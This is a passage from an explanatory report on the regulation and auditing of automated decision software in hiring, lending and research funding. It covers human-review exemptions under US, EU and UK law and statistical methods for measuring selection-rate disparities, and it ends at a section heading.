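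The rule is stricter about pre-screening. If the software alone rejects the lowest 60 per cent of applicants, the employer relies solely on its output at that stage, whatever weight the score has later.

### The EU AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act treats software for recruitment and for judging individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so it must meet requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do a limited job, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment that people will make. Software that spots duplicate applications or puts CVs into a common format would probably qualify.

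The employer's score would not qualify for the exemption at a weight of 40 per cent, 30 per cent or even 5 per cent. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work. A score that predicts from a CV how good an employee someone would be is a form of profiling.

This closes the loophole in New York's rule, but it also treats a score used only to break ties much like one that decides the outcome alone. The high-risk duties for recruitment and credit were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

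### Colorado's attempt at a middle course

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. It would have required employers and lenders to manage the risk of discrimination by high-risk systems. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's request. The state repealed the law in May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law requires notices, explanations and a right to human review instead of risk programmes and impact assessments.

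The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that "materially influences" an important decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The employer's score appears to meet both conditions at either weight.

The law's reach depends on what counts as trivial. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes two definitions on which the state sought comments in August 2026. The first would exclude only trifling or incidental factors from the law. The second would also exclude a score if independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

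An October draft used the second definition. Under that definition, the employer could argue that a 70 per cent weight for human marks is significantly larger than a 30 per cent weight for the score, though a 60/40 split would be harder to defend. If regulators looked only at the written weights, a cap on the score's weight could take an employer outside Colorado's law, much as it does in New York.

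The draft also made this harder by presuming that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the manager had independently analysed substantial evidence. The presumption would still arise if the manager had interviewed everyone and read their files, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

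In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation. A skilled manager and an accurate tool will often agree even if neither influences the other. He is right that agreement proves little, because a tool and a manager who each approve half of the applicants at random will still agree about half the time.

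But the employer can show what happened much more easily than the applicant can. It could have managers record a decision before they see the score, then compare that with their final decision. A presumption gives the employer a reason to keep such records.

Colorado adopted final rules in late November 2026, after a hearing on the October draft, so the wording of these tests may have changed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general can't yet enforce it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and that enforcement can't begin until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

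### What counts as human involvement

In some places, having a human reviewer exempts an organisation from the law on automated decisions. California's rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply only to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says that for an employer to avoid the rules, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

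The weight of the score doesn't matter under this test. The employer in the example is outside the rules if a qualified manager reviews every result, whether the score counts for 40 per cent or 90 per cent. But if the formula selects candidates automatically, the rules may well apply even at 30 per cent, because the staff who marked the interviews never looked at the score.

Hiding the score from interviewers keeps their marks independent of it, but the California test requires someone to look at the score. An employer can do both by having interviewers submit their marks first and then asking a different person to review the combined results.

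In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the inherited version of Article 22, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits most solely automated decisions without a special justification but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. UK courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

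The ICO had already explained what it expects of reviewers in guidance on the earlier law. They must play an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors. A manager who routinely applies the software's result does not count as such a reviewer. Many of the employers in the ICO's 2026 recruitment report would probably fail this test.

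The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and meeting this duty does not remove the Act's other duties. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an employer or lender using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, though. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants warned that their software could discriminate followed it as readily as the other participants followed theirs.

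Colorado gives people human review only if they ask for it after an unfavourable decision and it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the primary evidence, and understand the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output".

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, but the requirement to weigh the evidence implies enough time to read it. A manager with 300 rejections to check in an hour has 12 seconds for each, so she may be unable to consider the evidence even with full authority, excellent training and every document on her screen. Polish job-centre clerks had the formal power to override their software, but most lacked the time to look at cases in detail. An organisation could support its claim of meaningful review by recording how long reviewers spend and what they open.

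### Grants, loans and hiring

Most of these laws were written with employers and lenders in mind, and research grants fit them badly.

| Law | Hiring | Loans to individuals | Research grants | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Possibly | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Yes | Yes | Possibly | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | No | No | In force |
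| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Yes | Not listed | From 2 December 2027 |
| California's rules | Yes | Yes | Not listed | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | Yes | Yes | Not listed | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

Whether a law applies can also depend on the organisation's size and type. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits, but it does not cover state and local governments, according to a cover letter that Mondaq cites. A fellowship with an employment contract could count as hiring, and a doctoral studentship as an educational opportunity, even where a project grant to a university would count as neither.

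The GDPR and the UK Act do not list sectors, so a funder must consider whether a rejection significantly affects an individual. A researcher whose salary depends on a grant has a strong case that it does. The funder might reply that it judged the project rather than the researcher, or that the actual applicant was her university.

If AI alone rejected half of the proposals in the CRANE call, as Times Higher Education reported, those rejections had no human involvement. The rejected researchers' right to human intervention under the UK Act would then depend on whether losing a grant of up to £50,000 was significant enough. At "la Caixa", two experts read each proposal that the software flags, so the foundation has a much better argument that its rejections aren't solely automated, though that argument depends on how carefully the experts read.

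### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight legislators require. People struggle to notice when software has made a mistake, and they often make its results worse when they intervene. Requiring oversight can then do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame errors on the employee who was supposed to catch them.

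His argument applies especially to laws that exempt software because a person reviews it. An employer could add a manager who meets every part of California's test but reverses only one rejection in a hundred, no more accurately than chance. The employer's decisions would be no better than before, but it would no longer have to follow the rules on automated decisions.

Green proposes that institutions should have to justify their systems before using them. An agency would first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

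The 2022 trial at "la Caixa" shows what such evidence might look like for a funder. On Green's standard, its results would not have justified relying on the readers to reinstate good proposals, since none of those they reinstated won a grant. The trial also suggests that a rule like Green's has to allow trials in which the software has no effect on applicants, because a funder can't produce evidence without first trying the system.

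A defender of automation could object that Green holds software to a higher standard than people. Funders have never had to prove that their review panels choose well, and reviewers often disagree. If a funder must keep an unproven panel until it has proved that software and oversight work, applicants could be left with the worse system. This is a fair reason to measure both against the same standard, but a weaker one for using software without testing it first, because a faulty program repeats its errors.

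Another reply is that applicants may reasonably want human review even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. An applicant whose career break the software misread as unemployment can explain this to a person, who can reconsider the case and give reasons for the result. The GDPR and the UK Act reflect this purpose by linking human intervention to the right to give one's side and contest a decision. Human review also makes someone answerable for the decision, a concern that was part of Mari Moora's objection to AI assessment in Estonia.

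I think this reply successfully defends review on request, provided the reviewer is really willing to change the decision. It does not justify exempting software from other checks just because a person is involved. Only applicants who ask for a review get one, and a rejected applicant may not know she has grounds to ask. If 5 per cent of the imaginary funder's 600 rejected applicants asked, reviewers would see 30 cases. Unless the ten who deserved an award were more likely than the others to ask, those 30 would include an average of 0.5 of them.

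## Measuring selection rates across applicant types

An auditor who has all the decisions can find out whether some types of applicants fail more often than others, which a rejected applicant can't tell from her own result. The auditor chooses which applicant types to compare and at which stage, calculates their selection rates, tests whether chance could explain the difference, and looks for the cause.

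### Which types to compare

For employers, the law specifies some of the applicant types to measure. Under US federal guidelines, employers should keep records of applicants by sex and by race or ethnic group. New York City's bias audits cover the same characteristics and, as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains, combinations of them, such as Black women.

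The law usually doesn't protect first-time applicants, people in unusual fields or staff of small universities, and organisations rarely record these types in a form they can audit. A funder can identify some of them from its own files, which show, for example, who has applied before. To identify unusual fields, it needs a measure of precedent, such as a proposal's distance from the nearest past proposals. It should define the types before it looks at the results. If it tests 20 unrelated types at the usual 5 per cent level, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if it treats everyone alike.

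The consequences of a gap also depend on the applicant type. An employer that selects women at a lower rate may face a legal claim, but a funder that selects first-time applicants at a lower rate usually won't, and it may intend the gap because it rewards track records. A funder that says it wants newcomers, though, needs to know whether its software puts them at a disadvantage. Types can also overlap. First-time applicants tend to be younger, so a rule that disadvantages them could raise a question of age discrimination.

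### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

Suppose an employer selects 40 of 200 men and 6 of 40 women. The selection rates are 20 and 15 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{0.15}{0.20}=0.75.$$

The best-known threshold for this ratio is the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The employer in the example falls below this threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying, while a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

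A selection procedure isn't unlawful just because one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) makes this distinction in its title. Disparate impact is a legal claim, which an employer can answer by showing that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The four-fifths test may soon lose its official status. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the Justice Department objected in June to holding employers liable for unequal effects without regard to intent. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that in October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines,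 probably including the four-fifths test. Applicants could still sue under the statute itself. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that New York's law requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't ban software with poor ones.

When a screening stage removes few applications, the impact ratio can look reassuring even if rejection rates differ widely. Suppose a funder's software passes 92 per cent of men's proposals and 84 per cent of women's. The impact ratio is 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet the software rejects women twice as often as men. Auditors of pre-screening software should compare rejection rates as well.

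New York's auditors can also use a scoring rate, which the city defines as the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone. This rate can understate the gap among the few applicants who are selected. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio is about 0.85 at the median, but about 0.66 if the employer takes only the top 5 per cent.

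### Whether chance could explain the gap

An auditor can test a gap by dividing it by the amount that such gaps typically vary by luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use this version to study hiring software:

$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96.

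In the example, $\hat p$ is 46/240, or 19 per cent, and $z$ is 0.73. If men and women had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least this large would still appear about 46 per cent of the time. Selecting two more women would have closed the gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.34 to 1.65, so the data are about equally compatible with a severe disadvantage and a large advantage for women.

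Comparing each group with the most successful one makes chance a bigger problem. If five groups of 40 applicants each have a true selection rate of 20 per cent, the highest observed rate will typically be about 27 per cent and the lowest about 13. The impact ratio between those two groups would be just under half, even though the employer treated all five alike.

*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the impact ratio because, with thousands of applicants, even minor differences become statistically significant. If software passes 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 48 per cent of 10,000 women, the difference is statistically significant ($z$ = 2.8), but the impact ratio is 0.96. An auditor needs to report both the size of the gap and the range that chance allows.

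### How many applicants an audit needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. Auditors usually aim for 80 per cent. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people required. For two groups of equal size and a test at the 5 per cent level, it becomes

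$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)]}{(s_1-s_2)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number in each group. To detect a difference between 20 and 15 per cent, an auditor needs about 900 applicants in each group. The employer in the example had 40 women.

Unequal selection rates are harder to detect when a funder makes only a few dozen awards. Suppose the imaginary funder's 1,000 applicants are half men and half women, and 30 men and 20 women win. The impact ratio is 0.67, but the difference is not statistically significant ($z$ = 1.45). The split would have to reach 32 to 18, a ratio of 0.56, to be significant. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 6 and 4 per cent, the funder would need about 1,860 applicants of each sex, which would take nearly four calls of this size. A finding of "no significant difference" in one call is therefore weak evidence about whether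 the funder treats men and women equally.

The same funder could learn much more from its pre-screening, in which the software passes 400 of the 1,000 applications. If it passes 48 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women, again a ratio of 0.67, about 143 applicants of each sex are enough for the same power. A given ratio is easier to detect when the rates are near the middle of the scale because the difference in percentage points is much larger.

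### How pooling can hide a gap or create one

Combining funding calls or jobs provides more data. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar settings elsewhere. New York also lets auditors combine data from employers that use the same software. According to CIO Dive, an employer can rely on such an audit if it has contributed data from its own use of the software.

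But gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

| Call | Women funded | Men funded |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Health | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Both calls | 50 of 300 (17%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |

The pooled impact ratio is 1, although each call has a ratio of 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. For one vendor's software, every racial group's pooled ratio was above 0.8, but about 11 per cent of the positions they tested showed adverse impact on Black applicants. They used a stricter significance threshold because they tested many positions, and an auditor who runs hundreds of tests will find some gaps by chance.

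Pooling calls can also create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose one call funds 30 per cent of men and women alike, and another funds 10 per cent of each. If 200 men and 50 women apply to the first, and 50 men and 200 women to the second, the pooled rates are 26 per cent for men and 14 per cent for women. The reviewers didn't favour men in either call, but the funder may still want to ask why it gives less money to the subjects that more women study.

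A better method compares people within each call and then adds up the results. Suppose a funder runs ten calls, each with 100 women, 100 men and 20 awards, and women win eight awards in each. If sex made no difference, women would win ten per call on average. A shortfall of two in one call could easily be due to chance ($z$ = 0.9). Over ten calls, women win 80 awards instead of the expected 100, and a shortfall that large would rarely occur by chance ($z$ = 3.0). Opposite gaps in different calls can still cancel out in the total, so the funder should also look at each call separately.

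### Small groups and missing answers

Comparing selection rates by one characteristic at a time can also hide gaps. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications each from White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and selects 5 White men, 15 White women, 15 Black men and 5 Black women. Men and women each have a selection rate of 10 per cent, and so do Black and White applicants. Yet Black women and White men are only a third as likely to be selected as Black men and White women.

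New York City requires auditors to check these combinations. However, NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's consumer protection department, lets them leave any category with less than 2 per cent of the data out of the impact ratios. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. The exclusion has a reasonable motive, because a small group's rate can be low by chance. In a pool of 1,000, such a group has at most 19 people, and if the selection rate is 5 per cent, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of them will be selected, even under equal treatment. But the exclusion also means that audits are least likely to cover the people with the fewest precedents.

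Many applicants don't answer questions about themselves. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, race was missing for about 60 per cent of applicants. If the same share were missing from both groups in the earlier calculation, an auditor would need about 2,250 applicants in each to find 900 who had answered. Bommasani and colleagues also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so they expect to have missed some adverse impact.

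Missing answers can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. Suppose 200 women apply. Of the 80 who state their sex, 16 succeed (20 per cent), and of the 120 who don't, 12 succeed (10 per cent). Men succeed 20 per cent of the time whether they answer or not. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1, but the true ratio is 0.7. The auditor can't calculate the true ratio, but she can compare the success rates of people who answered and people who didn't, and a large difference is a warning that the reported ratio may be biased.

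US employers may soon have less of this information. A separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep data that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity, although some state and local rules would remain.

### Auditing the score, the human review and the final decision

Under the EEOC's guidelines, if the whole selection process has no adverse impact, enforcement agencies usually don't examine its parts. This "bottom line" approach makes it easy to miss what the software does, for example if the imaginary funder adds human readers who can reinstate any application the software rejects.

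| Stage | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the software | 160 of 500 (32%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Reinstated by readers | 68 of 340 (20%) | 26 of 260 (10%) |
| Funded after full review | 25 of 228 (11%) | 25 of 266 (9%) |
| Funded, of all applicants | 25 of 500 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |

The first row shows that the software passes far fewer women than men, and the second that readers put back twice as large a share of the women it rejected. Both differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance, but an auditor who looked only at the last row would miss them because the final rates are equal. The readers may have noticed good proposals that the software undervalued, or they may have been trying to balance the numbers. If the funder stopped using readers, the software's gap would carry over to the shortlist.

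Equal totals also don't help the individuals whom the software wrongly rejected at the first stage, since a woman rejected there gains nothing when the panel later funds a different woman.

These comparisons require records from every stage. If readers or panellists saw the score, a similar gap at two stages isn't independent confirmation.

### Looking for the cause with paired applications

Once an auditor has found a gap in selection rates, she can compare similar applicants to see where it comes from. If the gap between men and women disappears among applicants with the same number of earlier grants, the software is probably using earlier grants, or something closely related to them, to score applicants. This explains how the gap arises but doesn't justify it, since past panels may have favoured men.

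A paired test can isolate the effect of one detail in an application. For example, an auditor might run 400 pairs of applications through an employer's software, with the two applications in each pair identical except for the applicant's name.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 150 |
| Neither version passes | 222 |
| Only the man's version passes | 20 |
| Only the woman's version passes | 8 |

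The pass rates are 42.5 per cent for the men and 39.5 per cent for the women, an impact ratio of 0.93. The two applicants in each pair have the same qualifications, so only the 28 pairs with different results matter, and 20 of them favour the man. If the name did not tend to help either sex, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. In a comparison of 400 unrelated men with 400 unrelated women, the same difference in pass rates could easily arise by chance.

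Researchers also test employers this way. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones led to a callback. Funders would find it harder to test their reviewers like this, because invented proposals waste experts' time and a real proposal depends on a track record that reviewers can look up. But a funder can easily run altered copies of past proposals through its own software, at no risk to any applicant.

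A paired test measures only the effect of the detail that differs between the two applications. If software lowers scores for career breaks, it may treat "Anna" and "Adam" identically when both have taken a break, and still reject more women because more women take career breaks. With some software, testers have no such detail to change. Bommasani and colleagues studied a vendor that scores people on how they play online games. The games contain no names, but the researchers still found racial gaps.

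### Comparing later performance at the cutoff

An outcome test checks whether one group has to meet a higher standard. If a lender demands more from women than from men, women who barely qualify should repay more often than men who barely qualify.

Auditors have to compare borrowers at the margin of approval because group averages can mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Among 200 male borrowers, 100 have a 99 per cent chance and 100 have a 90 per cent chance, so about 94.5 per cent repay. Among 200 female borrowers, 20 have a 99 per cent chance and 180 have a 90 per cent chance, so about 91 per cent repay. An auditor who compared these averages might conclude that the lender was too generous to women, even though the lender applied the same 90 per cent threshold to both groups.

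Marginal cases are easier to find when selection follows a fixed score than when people decide. When people decide, researchers can use differences between strict and lenient screeners to find them, as Li and colleagues did in their study of interviews. Either way, few cases lie near the cutoff. A funder with 50 awards might have ten, far too few to compare by sex. The outcome measure must also be fair. If supervisors underrate women, the women who only just got the job will seem to do worse than they did, and the test could fail to show that they had to meet a higher standard.

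The selective labels problem limits any audit based on later performance. One common measure is the equal opportunity difference, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines as the gap between two groups' true positive rates. The true positive rate, or recall, is here the share of deserving applicants whom the system selects. Suppose an employer hires 50 women and 40 do well. If 10 of the women it rejected would also have done well, its true positive rate for women is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. If 40 of the rejected women would have done well, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent. The employer cannot tell which rate is correct because its records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

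An auditor could treat the panel's past choices as the correct answers, but software that reproduced the panel's prejudices would then look accurate.

### Rereading a random sample of rejections

Only a fresh look at rejected applications gives direct evidence about them. Suppose software rejects 400 applications and staff read a random 50 in full without finding one that deserved to go forward. The result sounds excellent, but the sample could have missed the errors. If a share $p$ of the rejections is wrong, the chance of finding none in 50 is roughly

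$$(1-p)^{50}.$$

This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.06. Dividing 3 by the sample size, a common shortcut called the rule of three, gives the same answer. The false rejection rate could therefore still be about 6 per cent, or 24 of the 400 applications. (An exact calculation, which accounts for the share of the pool that staff have read, gives 21.) That would be a serious loss for a funder that makes 50 awards. To rule out even four false rejections with the same confidence, staff would have to read about 210 of the 400.

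Samples this small also can't show whether the software wrongly rejects one group more often. To detect a difference between error rates of 2 and 5 per cent with 80 per cent power, an auditor would need staff to read about 580 rejected applications from each group.

Staff can find more errors by reading more of the low-precedent cases. In the earlier example of 600 rejections, staff who read 50 low-precedent cases would find about three deserving proposals, compared with fewer than one in a random sample of 50. To estimate the overall error rate, the funder would still need to read some of the other rejections and weight the results from each group by the group's size.

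Neither sample will reveal errors that the readers share with the software, such as marking down unfamiliar work.

### What a gap in selection rates cannot settle

Suppose an audit with plenty of data finds that software passes 48 per cent of men's proposals and 32 per cent of women's. The men's proposals may better meet the funder's criteria. Women may have had less time and money for preliminary work, so that equally able researchers produced unequal proposals. Or the software may have learned to predict the scores of past panels that undervalued women. Any of these would produce the same rates, and more than one could be true.

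The right response depends on the explanation. If women lacked time and money, a preparation grant might provide them, but correcting the software won't. If the target is biased, the funder has to change what the software predicts. The causes can also contribute to one another, because a weaker track record today may result from an early rejection, as the Dutch study of narrow misses suggests.

Equal selection rates don't rule out bias either. If women submit stronger proposals than men on average, an impact ratio of 1 could mean that the software is scoring their proposals too low.

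Selection rates also leave out people who never applied. Suppose 100 women apply to a funder and ten win grants. The next year, the funder advertises more widely, and 200 women apply and 14 win. Women's selection rate falls from 10 to 7 per cent, although more women win grants. The EEOC's guidelines allow for this by noting that special recruiting can make a pool of applicants atypical. Conversely, if a funder discourages women and only the most confident apply, their selection rate may be high.

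The funder could compare its applicants with everyone eligible, such as all researchers in the field within ten years of their doctorate. If women made up 45 per cent of those researchers but only 25 per cent of applicants, the funder would know that many eligible women had not applied. It would have to ask them whether the reason was the software, the funder's reputation, their universities or a better offer elsewhere.

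## What audits have found and missed in practice

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to make employers audit hiring software for bias. Under Local Law 144, an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify applicants. Since then, researchers and state officials have looked at what employers published and how closely the city checked it.

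### What New York's audits leave out

The selection or scoring rates and impact ratios in these audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, or to test whether the scores predict who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would therefore tend to get excellent ratios.

The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but one who hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Access is a bigger problem. Most employers lease their software, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. An auditor can calculate a gap from a table of results but may be unable to find out what caused it.

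New York City's guidance doesn't require employers to act on audit results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but employers don't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144, so enforcement depends on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

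### 391 employers and 18 audits

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants for 13 (about 3 per cent).

Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that its score carried too little weight to fall under the city's definition. Others may have sent their notices by email, posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, or commissioned one and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the lack of a published audit doesn't show whether an employer complied. The city keeps no central register that would settle the question.

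Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with good results may be more likely to publish. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a poor ratio. If 40 of those with good results publish and only five of those with poor results do, 89 per cent of the published audits will show good results.

Employers have a motive to choose this way. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. In December 2025, New York State also wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. A rejected applicant could try to use a poor published ratio as evidence, so the employers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish them.

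### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the report. The city had found one problem when it examined 32 companies' audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

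The 17 suspected violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Some may turn out to be harmless, but even if half did, the city would have missed most of the real ones.

The city took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and this method could not have identified an employer that should have published an audit but hadn't.

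Complaints were the other way to find such employers. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline and found that 75 per cent of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, and according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it hadn't checked whether its system was picking them up. Even with a working hotline, applicants would have had trouble complaining about software they didn't know an employer was using.

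Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more to enforce the law. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits, report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller's staff had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to find much because its hotline lost most of the test calls and its review covered only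 employers that had published audits.

The department has since gained a new commissioner and more resources. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September and has published a warning about harmful uses of algorithms. In October it proposed a rule that would stop firms from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. Its largest settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software. The city council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

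### One vendor's records from 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues, an independent team with better data, found problems that a New York audit could easily miss. Their records came from pymetrics, the vendor of the game-based tests, and cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The pymetrics games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model labelled applicants who scored above 0.5 "recommend" and those who scored below it "do not recommend". For the average position, it recommended about 58 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because positions attracted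 an average of 2,404 applications and managers were unlikely to look at people the software hadn't recommended.

In the pooled data, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratios between these rates were all above 0.8, but testing each position separately revealed adverse impact.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
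|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact, of those tested | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Number of those applications | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling the figures concealed much of the disparity, as the last row shows. At the affected positions, another 11,513 of 39,986 applications from Black candidates would have passed at the top group's rate. That implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with a pooled gap of less than 6. The 29-point figure is somewhat inflated because it compares Black candidates with whichever group did best at each position, but chance can't account for most of the difference. Even grouping positions by broad occupation brought the ratios back above 0.8 everywhere except architecture and engineering.

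Researchers at the vendor, pymetrics, had already published an analysis that pooled all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. An outside team, with funding from pymetrics, had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both studies can be correct and still miss adverse impact, because a model that treats groups alike in its training data may not do so among the people who later apply for a particular job.

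Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's official example of an audit appears to merge data from different positions and employers. An auditor who followed it could have reported the pooled ratios for this software and met the law's requirements.

The study doesn't show that the software broke the law or turned away better candidates. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job and didn't know whom employers hired. Game-based tests may also work differently from software that reads CVs.

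### The same people rejected repeatedly

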